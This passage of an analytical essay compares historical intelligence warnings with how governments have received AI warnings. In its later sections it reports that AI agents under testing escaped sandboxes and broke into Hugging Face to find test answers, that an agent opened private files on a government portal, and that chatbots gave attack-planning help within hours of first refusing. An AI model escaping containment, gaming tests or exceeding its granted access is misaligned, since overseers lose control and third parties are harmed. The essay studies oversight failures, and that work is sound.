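Few governments seem to have practised any response to a warning about AI. In 2025 Mitre urged the United States to prepare plans for a loss of control over AI and for a Chinese lead. In May 2026 Langan Riekhof and Lin were still recommending that governments write and rehearse plans for technological surprises. Israel's leaders argued in 1973 about using their call-up system, but the system already existed. A leader who accepts a warning about AI may have to devise a response before acting, which is one more reason not to accept the warning.

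Langan Riekhof and Lin add that inquiries usually ask why nobody gave a better warning. They think inquiries should also ask why policymakers had no contingency plan, because blaming the warning lets policymakers avoid responsibility for their own inaction.

### Obstacles common to both

Warnings about AI face some of the same obstacles as warnings of attack. Generous and colleagues report a "deep reluctance" to spend money on protection against threats that may never materialise. Officials showed the same reluctance before September 2001, although they believed the warnings about al-Qaeda.

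Warnings about AI also have to compete for attention. Leaders received many warnings of a pandemic before Covid-19, and Langan Riekhof and Lin think more immediate events distracted them. Research papers and patents give plenty of early notice of new technology, but somebody has to work out which developments matter. Early claims of a breakthrough are often exaggerated or wrong. Cold fusion, for example, would have transformed energy production, but other laboratories could not reproduce it.

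Fixed assumptions about a rival's abilities may be the most important similarity. They misled Israeli officers about Hamas and have also misled governments about new technology.

### Technological surprise and the Soviet bomb

Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as a development in technology that unexpectedly overturns the assumptions behind a government's plans, alters an important strategic field and so requires a major response. Because nobody has to intend the surprise, the definition covers all the AI dangers discussed here, whereas a definition of surprise attack covers only some actions by a rival. They acknowledge that requiring a major response makes the definition awkward, because policymakers' reactions then partly determine which surprises count as strategic.

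Langan Riekhof and Lin use the first Soviet atomic test as an example, writing that it came at least five years earlier than expected. American intelligence had been trying to forecast the test since 1946. The memorandum they cite, the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), was addressed to President Harry Truman and dated 6 July. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the first date and nearly four years before the second, so the memorandum does not support their claim of at least five years.

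Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, attributes much of the error to what CIA analysts believed about the Soviet uranium supply. They concluded from prewar geological surveys that the Soviet Union had very little usable ore, and they trusted Western controls to keep out foreign ore and equipment. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping thirty tons of exceptionally pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in extracting uranium metal from ore, and shipping papers later showed some of it going to a uranium plant near Moscow.

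The shipments implied that the Soviet Union could be making as much as sixty tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noticed this, but decided that a programme of that size was impossible because they thought the country did not have enough ore. They did not know that Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals. They also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project, although the Soviet Union had spies inside that project and knew that a bomb would work.

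The analysts never wrote a warning here, so leaders had none to ignore. The analysts' failure was in interpretation, and it closely resembles Israel's "conception" of 1973, which was also based on what the enemy lacked. Langan Riekhof and Lin find a similar assumption behind the surprise over DeepSeek. Outside observers had thought that China could not get far without the most advanced chips.

The United States learned of the Soviet atomic test within weeks because it had started building a detection system in 1947, when its analysts thought a Soviet bomb was years away. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, describes how an American weather plane picked up radioactive debris between Japan and Alaska on 3 September 1949. On 20 September, CIA analysts outside the detection work again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Truman announced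 the test three days later.

AI offers no proof as clear as an atomic explosion, which either happens or does not, and which scatters debris across borders. A rival's new AI model gives off nothing from which another country could learn what the model can do.

That October, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Congress, "I don't think we were taken by surprise," because the estimate was off by only a few months. He was evidently counting from the earliest date. A senator who had heard the mid-1953 estimate read aloud called it a "very bad mis-estimate". An AI forecaster who gives both an earliest and a most likely date could face the same dispute afterwards.

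### Sputnik, October 1957

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch surprised mainly the American press and public, though Langan Riekhof and Lin call it a surprise to the United States. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley 2017) quotes an estimate from December 1955 that the Soviet Union could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and another from March 1957 that it could do so that year. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, also briefed President Dwight Eisenhower and the National Security Council several times. Ryan and Keeley both worked for the CIA and had some reason to defend it, but the dated estimates support their account.

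The CIA also warned about the consequences. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an adviser to the agency's leaders, urged the United States to launch a satellite first for the sake of its prestige. Nelson Rockefeller, an assistant to the president, called this "a race that we cannot afford to lose" in May 1955. But that autumn the administration chose a Navy rocket that would be ready a year later than the Army's alternative. Eisenhower wanted a scientific project that would not expose or delay the military's missiles. He also wanted to establish that satellites could pass freely over other countries, which would help later spy satellites.

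The CIA had given strategic warning of Sputnik but very little tactical warning. Its report of 30 September 1957 left the impression that no launch was imminent. In a 1958 review quoted by Ryan and Keeley, the CIA conceded that it had said the Soviet Union *could* launch in 1957 but had never predicted that it *would*. Forecasts about AI often leave the same gap, because a model's ability to do something harmful does not show that anyone will use it that way.

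Eisenhower said after the launch that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". Many Americans took the satellite as proof that Soviet missiles could reach them, and a history published by NASA calls his failure to foresee the psychological effect his greatest error in the crisis. In terms of the cost-loss rule, he judged the probability well but underestimated the loss. His policy did have one success. No country protested when Sputnik passed over its territory, so the Soviet Union helped establish the principle he wanted, that satellites may pass over other countries.

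### Which findings apply to AI

Jervis's account of how people fit contrary evidence into their existing beliefs applies best to warnings about AI. Analysts explained away the calcium reports even though these involved no attack and, in Steury's view, no Soviet deception about uranium. The explanation that people ignore warnings because responding is burdensome also applies, and it should be stronger for AI whenever the proposed response is to slow down unilaterally.

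Dahl's finding about precise intelligence applies to some AI dangers. A test showing that a particular model can break into well-defended networks is specific enough to justify holding that model back. But a forecast that AI will become dangerous within several years may stay vague until the danger has arrived, so leaders who wait for a warning as specific as Marwan's may never get one.

We can learn little about AI accidents from Gat's list of thirteen successful surprises, because nobody chooses the moment of an accident. His finding is more relevant to a rival state, which could keep a new capability secret until it was ready to use it.

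Betts's claim that leaders' disbelief matters more than missing intelligence is also hard to extend to AI. Neither of these two cases supports it, though two cases can't establish how often technological surprises follow a warning. Truman received a mistaken estimate, and better analysis of the calcium might have helped him. Eisenhower received a correct estimate and believed it, but he needed a better judgment of how Americans would react.

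## How have warnings about AI been received so far?

Historians of Pearl Harbor can read the decoded messages and the testimony of the officers involved. The record on AI covers less than two years and consists largely of news reports, company statements and legal claims that no court has tested. Still, it is often clear at which stage the warning process failed. Sometimes nobody sent a warning. In other cases the recipient may have disbelieved it, or believed it and still not acted.

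### DeepSeek's published research

DeepSeek did little to hide its progress before it released R1 on 20 January 2025. In May 2024 the company published a paper on an earlier model, V2, explaining how the model's design made it cheaper to train and use. In November it released a preview of the reasoning model that became R1. In late December it published a technical report on V3, the model it built R1 on. The report compared V3 with leading American models and put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

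These publications support Langan Riekhof and Lin's claim that anyone could have followed China's progress. Their claim that most AI researchers were not shocked has weaker support, because the commentary they cite appeared after R1's release, when it was easy to claim to have seen it coming. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, also wrote in January 2025 that V3 should have caught people's attention a month earlier. The Cipher Brief, however, reported that many leading American developers were surprised. Researchers may well have known that DeepSeek was good without expecting it to catch up so soon. The clearest evidence, the V3 report, appeared less than four weeks before R1.

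Langan Riekhof and Lin also explain why outside observers were wrong to think that China needed the most advanced chips. American export controls had limited its access to them, so Chinese engineers wrote software that made better use of the chips they had. Programmers had known for decades how to tailor software to particular hardware, but had done so less often as computing power became cheaper.

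More contact with researchers might have corrected the mistake about chips. But there is no public record of an official dismissing a specific warning about R1, so the case reveals little about how receptive officials were.

### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Researchers can use games to observe how people respond to warnings about AI more advanced than any yet built. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of such games called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to sixteen players meet for two hours, with no preparation, to discuss a crisis set twelve to eighteen months in the future. In many runs they play the president's senior security officials, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them, they discuss what to recommend, and then the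 crisis changes, usually for the worse.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario that begins with intelligence agencies warning that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

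The players had to decide whether to believe both claims, and they wanted the government to be able to judge such claims itself. They asked for a better understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad, and an agreed way of working with the companies that build it. They also wanted officials to be able to work out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. To speed up American developers, players often proposed more investment and looser energy regulation. They also discussed giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

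All the players received the same warning, but they recommended very different responses. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to hinder China's programme or accelerate America's. Others worried more about the safety of AGI and were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who expected the first country to gain a decisive advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

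The Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025, begins with a surprise cyberattack. An unknown attacker has taken control of vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators attribute the attack to AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own) that no one controls. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war and the United States should prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. These responses were hard to combine, so many players wanted a faster way to identify an attacker. They also found a few measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data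 centres that might be compromised.

In three table-top exercises, European officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the games in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. They were held in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with fifteen to twenty senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model backed by the players' own government, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone could run it.

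The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also could not independently assess FlowGPT and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. Stalin had a similar reason to resist evidence that his pact with Hitler had failed.

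Elected politicians have played too. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game with members of two committees of the House of Representatives. In the game, described in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, the lawmakers played the American side in a crisis over Taiwan, and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine played the Chinese side. American intelligence had detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the military needed. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten possible targets. The lawmakers spread theirs widely, and the agent responded by concentrating its tokens on West Coast ports, where it caused three to five days of disruption. Later it attacked logistics software that the lawmakers had left undefended. The lawmakers had taken the warning seriously, but like the commanders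 in the Pacific in 1941, they did not know where the attack would come.

#### What the games can show

The games are poor evidence of whether real leaders would listen. In a game the players have gathered to discuss the warning, so they can't ignore it the way a busy president can. They also don't have to live with the results of a false alarm, as real leaders would if they accelerated an AI programme or confronted China because of a mistaken report.

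RAND chose players with relevant knowledge or an interest in AI and security, so they are not a random sample of leaders either. RAND reports that only 17 of the 50 players in the Robot Insurgency runs were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. When Girven, also of RAND, described the project, he counted 52 runs of nine scenarios. He wrote that the purpose was preparedness, not prediction.

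RAND's note-takers look for information, capabilities and plans that the players seem to lack, so the reports unsurprisingly recommend more of all three. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a game about AI-designed viruses that was run ten times with 119 participants. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They may be right, but people who ask for better warnings in a game may still ignore warnings when they are in office.

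The games are more informative about what happens after a leader accepts a warning. If experienced officials in a game can't say what counts as a crisis, or find they have no plan for one, a real cabinet would probably have the same difficulty.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from outside systems. Some of the AI agents in the tests got out and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese article on a later lawsuit, reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

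Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They believe the agents were looking for the answers to the test. The agents exploited two flaws in the software that processed datasets, one of which exposed passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face said the agents reached no customer content except five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

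The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, which had lost control of its agents. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

In August, OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and said it was isolating its sandboxes better, restricting internet access and monitoring its agents more closely. Axios reported that OpenAI had also paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks.

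The new precautions did not prevent another escape. According to a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes but was slow to respond: nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

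California also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs before the July attack. According to the complaint, the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The allegations are unproven, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. The total also includes at least one incident after July, so it is a poor measure of what OpenAI knew at the time. California would need to show which incidents preceded the attack, who in the company knew about them, and whether they pointed to an escape of this kind.

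Congress took up the matter in September. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and provide documents, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026). He held a hearing on 30 September, which Liu describes in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Hawley said Altman had declined to appear, and argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. The senators disagreed about whether slowing AI development would give China the lead.

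### The Medicare portal

An earlier intrusion might have alerted OpenAI before July if anyone had noticed it. In June, one of its agents collecting data on public health spending in Australia entered three government websites, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It opened private files as well as public ones. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that OpenAI said the intrusion was unintentional and the agent did not reach patient records.

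The warning then took three months to reach the Australian government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI has a record of the intrusion |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the government |
| About 36 hours later | Someone in the government notices the email |

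OpenAI apparently took almost eight weeks to learn what its agent had done. It then took about four weeks to tell the Australian government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman in early September, about a week before the government received formal notice. OpenAI wrote to a low-level public email address, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

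Better procedures would have shortened most of these delays. OpenAI needed a rule about whom to tell and how quickly, and the government needed an address that somebody monitored. The Democratic National Committee's help desk was a similar obstacle in 2015. OpenAI later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

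The agent seems to have done little harm, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach minor. But the same delay could do serious harm in a faster incident. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. The email sat unnoticed for more than three times that long.

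The Australian government acted fairly quickly once the warning arrived. It ordered a review in September and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government published the recommendations but not the review's findings. The government plans a regulator that can test models independently and penalise companies, but it has agreed only to "consider" making companies report dangerous behaviour within a set time.

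A parliamentary committee with members from both main parties had already written to Albanese in October with its own proposals. It wanted outside experts to audit the leading AI companies and report risks to the government, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. Until new legislation passes, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report them.

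### Public warnings and the American government

Other warnings in 2026, addressed to the public or to Congress, included the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* and a congressional briefing by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. Such warnings had at least some influence on Hawley. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the senator supported his inquiry by citing recent warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence.

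President Trump was less receptive, at least to calls for regulation. In mid-September, Axios reported, he rejected guardrails for AI and said the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and according to the Associated Press, it relies on the companies to police themselves. On 25 September, the United States had also announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, and the two governments planned a further exchange by November.

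It is hard to tell from this whether Trump disbelieved the warnings. A leader who thinks a danger is real but regulation too burdensome would choose a voluntary accord and a channel for incidents, which require little and do not slow American companies down, but so might one who thinks the danger imaginary and wants to quieten critics. In late September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, which is an objection to the response and does not show how likely he thinks the danger is. The senators who feared giving China the lead were also arguing mainly about the drawbacks of responding.

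In November the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, published a more specific warning. Its staff had covertly tested the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that all four applied their safety restrictions at first, but within twelve hours each had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack.

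This test is easier to check than a forecast, since other testers can repeat it. But OpenAI replied that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer models were safer. Companies replace their models so often that they can usually say this about a published test, and sometimes it will be true. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the tests, said she would seek hearings in the next Congress, so it is too early to say whether Congress will act on the results.

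### Where the warnings stopped

The clearest failures came before any political leader had a decision to make.

| Case | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Apparently nobody turned the published research into a warning for officials |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring missed the escape, and the victim disclosed it first |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI missed the intrusion, then took about four weeks to report it to an unwatched address |
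| Training run of 20 September | OpenAI allegedly detected the escape but let the run continue for two hours |
| Calls for American regulation | Trump heard them and declined, and whether he believed the danger is unclear |

None of these is a plain case of disbelief like Stalin's note on Merkulov's report, but that may only be because disbelief takes longer to discover. Historians know what Stalin wrote because they eventually saw the document. Whatever OpenAI's managers or Trump's advisers wrote about warnings in 2026 is mostly still private, though California's lawsuit may make some of it public. Journalists also favour incidents with a date and a victim, so an analyst whose superior threw away their memo on AI would not appear in the table.

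The incidents suggest that some warnings are lost through ordinary faults, such as an inbox that nobody reads. Governments and companies can fix such faults without making any leader more open-minded.

### When the danger has not arrived

Germany's attack showed that Stalin was wrong to dismiss the warnings he received. Nobody can yet say whether leaders are wrong to dismiss forecasts that AI will escape human control on a large scale or help to kill millions of people. If neither happens, the warnings may have been false alarms, or a response nobody noticed, such as a company quietly fixing a dangerous model, may have prevented the harm.

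The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence either way. Suppose a warning gives a 30% chance of a disaster in the next five years, spread evenly at 6% a year. If the first year passes without one, the chance of a disaster in the remaining four is 24 out of 94, or about 26%. A leader who was right to act on the warning at 30% would probably still be right to act on it a year later, unless the threshold for acting was between 26% and 30%.

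The break-ins of 2026 confirmed a narrower warning, that agents in testing could escape and attack other people's systems. They also made the larger forecasts somewhat more believable, but did not settle whether those forecasts are right, because breaking into a website to find the answers to a test falls far short of doing lasting harm to a country.

Under the cost-loss rule, a leader who refuses a cheap precaution against a fairly likely disaster makes a mistake even if the disaster never comes. For surprise attacks, scholars can compare many past warnings with what happened next. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. A critic who calls a leader's refusal to act on an AI warning unreasonable is therefore relying on a probability that the leader may reasonably dispute.

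## Do false alarms make leaders stop listening, and would they with AI?

A leader who has heard several warnings of an AI disaster and seen none may reasonably wonder whether to keep listening. Any service that warns early enough to be useful raises the same doubt, because most of its alarms will probably be false.

In the invented century, a true alarm comes in 4% of years and a false one in 19%, so about 83% of alarms are false. The service is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance of a serious danger that year from 5% to about 17%, and silence lowers it to just over 1%. Under the cost-loss rule, leaders should therefore respond to an alarm whenever the response costs less than about 17% of the loss it would prevent.

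Few leaders are in office long enough to learn this from experience. A leader who governs for eight years has about a 60% chance of hearing one or more alarms, all of them false, and only about a 28% chance of ever hearing a true one.

Some loss of trust is reasonable. Suppose a new leader thinks the service is equally likely to be as good as described or to be worthless, sounding the same number of alarms at random. The leader should then give the first alarm about an 11% chance of being right. A worthless service would produce five false alarms in a row about twice as often as a good one, so after five the leader should give the next alarm about a 9% chance. The drop is small, so a leader who stops listening altogether has overreacted.

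### Earlier alarms in Hawaii and Europe

In June 1940, as France was falling, General Marshall ordered the Army in Hawaii to prepare for a possible raid from across the Pacific. Short's predecessor, Charles Herron, moved his troops into field positions with live ammunition and kept them on alert for about six weeks, but no raid came. In December 1941 the commanders heard that Japanese officials in Honolulu were burning their codes. Moretti writes in *Political-Military Surprises and the Conditions that Cause Them* that they were not alarmed because similar reports earlier in the year had come to nothing. Admiral Bloch discounted the submarine report on the morning of the attack for much the same reason.

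The cry-wolf effect explains these small dismissals better than the surprise at Pearl Harbor as a whole. Kimmel and Short took command in February 1941, so neither had ordered the 1940 alert and then had to call it off. They also believed the war warning of November 1941, but expected the attack elsewhere.

Hitler's attack on Western Europe is a clearer case. He postponed it repeatedly between the autumn of 1939 and the spring of 1940, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings came from the deputy head of German military intelligence, an informant of the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. His warnings were correct when he gave them, but Grabo argues in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that each apparent false alarm made the next warning harder to believe. She says neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the attack that finally came on 10 May 1940.

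Stalin also saw several predicted dates pass. Hitler's order of December 1940 called for preparations to be complete by 15 May 1941, but he later postponed the invasion. A source who reported a mid-May date could therefore have been well informed and still have looked wrong by June.

Grabo concludes from such cases that a good intelligence service may look less reliable than one that notices the danger late. Better collection and sharper analysis let it warn earlier, but the earlier the warning, the more time the enemy has to delay or change plans. She would rather teach leaders that a delay is no reason to relax than have intelligence officers hold back warnings.

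### Israel's "Blue-White" alert, 1973

Anwar Sadat called 1971 the "year of decision", but it passed without a war, and he kept making threats in 1972. By 1973, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*, Israeli intelligence officers regarded him as "a case of crying wolf".

That spring the evidence grew stronger. Mirage aircraft from Libya and Hunters from Iraq arrived in Egypt in April. Under Israel's "conception", Egypt was waiting for long-range air power, and these aircraft gave it some. Other reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. But on 24 April Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told the government that the likelihood of Egypt opening fire in May was "very small", according to minutes quoted by Shalom (2024) in *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*. Zeira argued that Egypt knew it was militarily weaker,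 and that the Soviet Union kept telling the Arab states that a war would be a disaster.

Eight days earlier, a speaker at a General Staff meeting had been less sure that Moscow could hold Egypt back. He said that if the Egyptians decided to fight, they would do so even if the Russians told them not to. Shalom thinks the speaker was most likely Zeira himself.

Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, and David Elazar, the chief of staff, prepared for war anyway. The resulting alert, called Blue-White, lasted several months. Reservists trained intensively, and the army formed new armoured units and stockpiled ammunition and spare parts. Estimates of the cost differ, but most are ten million dollars or more. No attack came in May, so Zeira appeared to have been right.

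Zeira's success did at least as much harm as the false alarm. The Israeli journalist Ben-Yishai, looking back at the war in *Despite opening fiasco, Yom Kippur War ended in an overwhelming military victory*, says that Zeira's standing rose so much that Golda Meir, Dayan and Elazar set aside their own worries in October. Israeli officers had also believed since 1971 that their army was deterring Egypt and Syria. The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), an opinion article, argues that this belief gained most of its strength that spring, when war did not come despite the signs on the ground.

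The Americans drew similar lessons. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* quotes an intelligence official who recalled that nobody in the American agencies differed much from the view that October was another war scare, like those they had seen repeatedly since May. Officials also thought negotiations had averted an attack in May, which gave them more faith in diplomacy. The agencies had formally estimated in May that war was unlikely "in the next few weeks", and they didn't begin another such estimate until Henry Kissinger asked for one at the end of September.

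But the experience of May did not make Israel's leaders deaf to every warning, since they believed Ashraf Marwan's message on the last morning.

The preparations for Blue-White then helped Israel recover. Ben-Yishai says reserve units collected their equipment and reached the fronts within hours instead of days. The alert had also produced the forward camp that Gat credits with helping to save the Golan. So the alert probably delayed the call-up in October, but made it faster once it began.

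Historians still disagree about whether Blue-White was a false alarm. Ben-Yishai writes that Sadat and President Hafez al-Assad of Syria did intend to attack in May, but Assad backed out because he wanted more Soviet tanks. Others believe Israel's preparations deterred them. Gelber (2013), in *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception*, rejects the whole story and argues from minutes from the time and Egyptian memoirs that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent and called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem.

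Gelber attributes the excitement to the aircraft from Libya and Iraq, which had undermined the conception. The government then directed the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, roughly when war came, but the army did not heed the directive. Minutes of meetings are better evidence of what Israel's leaders thought in 1973 than memories are, though they can't establish what Assad intended. If Gelber is right, the warning was not to blame for the full cost of the call-up.

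### Zeira's two parrots

In Zeira's story of two parrots, one always predicts war and the blue one always predicts peace. The listener should ignore both, because a prediction that never changes gives no information about today. The story makes it seem sensible to believe the blue parrot, but that bird has a better record only because peace is more common than war.

A warning service is useful if it sounds the alarm more often before a war than at other times, as the invented service does. Grabo thinks a service that always gave the worst interpretation would lose all credibility. But she also thinks leaders should hear about some dangers even when they are unlikely. She believes the Navy would probably have dispersed the fleet if it had been told in early December 1941 that Japan had a 10% chance of attacking Pearl Harbor.

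### What researchers have measured

Historians can seldom separate the effect of a false alarm from everything else that shaped a leader's decision. Psychologists and meteorologists have better data, though mostly about ordinary people.

Shlomo Breznitz, an Israeli psychologist, ran some of the first experiments on false alarms and described them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then warned them of another. The second warning generally frightened them less, judging by physical signs such as heart rate. However, people can still take precautions when they are less afraid.

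Tornado warnings allow a test outside the laboratory, because about three-quarters of those in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. In regions where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, comparable tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The study did not observe how people responded to warnings, so other differences between regions could explain part of the result. Even if false alarms caused the whole increase, its size would imply that most people were still listening to warnings.

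Surveys give mixed results. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor et al., 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. But residents' estimates of the false-alarm rate did not match the real rate, so it is unclear how the false alarms affected them.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual rate of false alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents would take shelter. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they would shelter. Perhaps anxious people notice more false alarms and take more care. The surveys relied on self-reports, which may differ from what people do when a siren sounds.

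LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested whether people would respond better to forecasts with fewer false alarms or with a stated probability. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the roads froze. The computer advising them gave some groups more false alarms than others. Making false alarms slightly less common had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both.

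Near misses can also make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked people to judge the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, but participants rated the lucky manager much more like the successful one than the one who failed. In a second experiment, participants who knew about earlier near misses took more risks with a simulated Mars rover.

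Near misses do not always have this effect. In 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin reported that people became less cautious when they saw a near miss as a danger they had withstood, and more cautious when it reminded them how close the damage had come.

These studies suggest that the cry-wolf effect on the public is real in some settings but usually fairly small. False alarms may affect political leaders more, because a government that mobilises its army for an attack that never comes loses money and perhaps its reputation, while a family that shelters from a tornado that never comes loses only a few minutes. Leaders also hear few alarms, so one false alarm may influence them more. No comparable study has measured this effect in heads of government.

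### False alarms, early alarms and averted dangers

A warning may fail to come true because the danger never existed, because it will arrive later than predicted, or because somebody prevented it. If the danger never existed, a leader should usually trust the source a little less. If it is only late, the leader should trust the source's timing less, but may have reason to worry more. If somebody prevented it, the leader should trust the source more.

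The effort to fix the "millennium bug" shows how hard it is to tell a false alarm from a warning that prevented harm. Programmers had warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Many people decided that the danger had been a hoax. Programmers who had found and fixed faulty code disagreed, with good reason. One way to test the warning is to look at countries that took it less seriously and spent much less. They also had few serious failures, so some of the money was probably unnecessary.

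The distinction can greatly change a source's record. If six of the nineteen false alarms in the invented century were early warnings or averted dangers, the source was right about the danger in ten of its twenty-three warnings, or 43% instead of 17%. But anyone whose prediction fails can claim that it was early or that the warning worked. Leaders should ask for evidence, such as a captured plan or a repaired fault, before accepting such a claim.

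### The record of alarms about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly convincing text. The company held back the largest version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Two computer scientists published a copy of the model that August, and OpenAI released its own full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

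GPT-2 itself seems to have done little harm, so the fear about that model was largely mistaken, but similar fears about later models were mostly just early. In 2023 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, began counting websites filled with unreliable AI-written text. It found 49 in its first survey and more than a thousand by late 2024. OpenAI had described its decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model as an experiment in how to release such models, and was open about its uncertainty, but people still cite GPT-2 as the model that was supposedly too dangerous to release.

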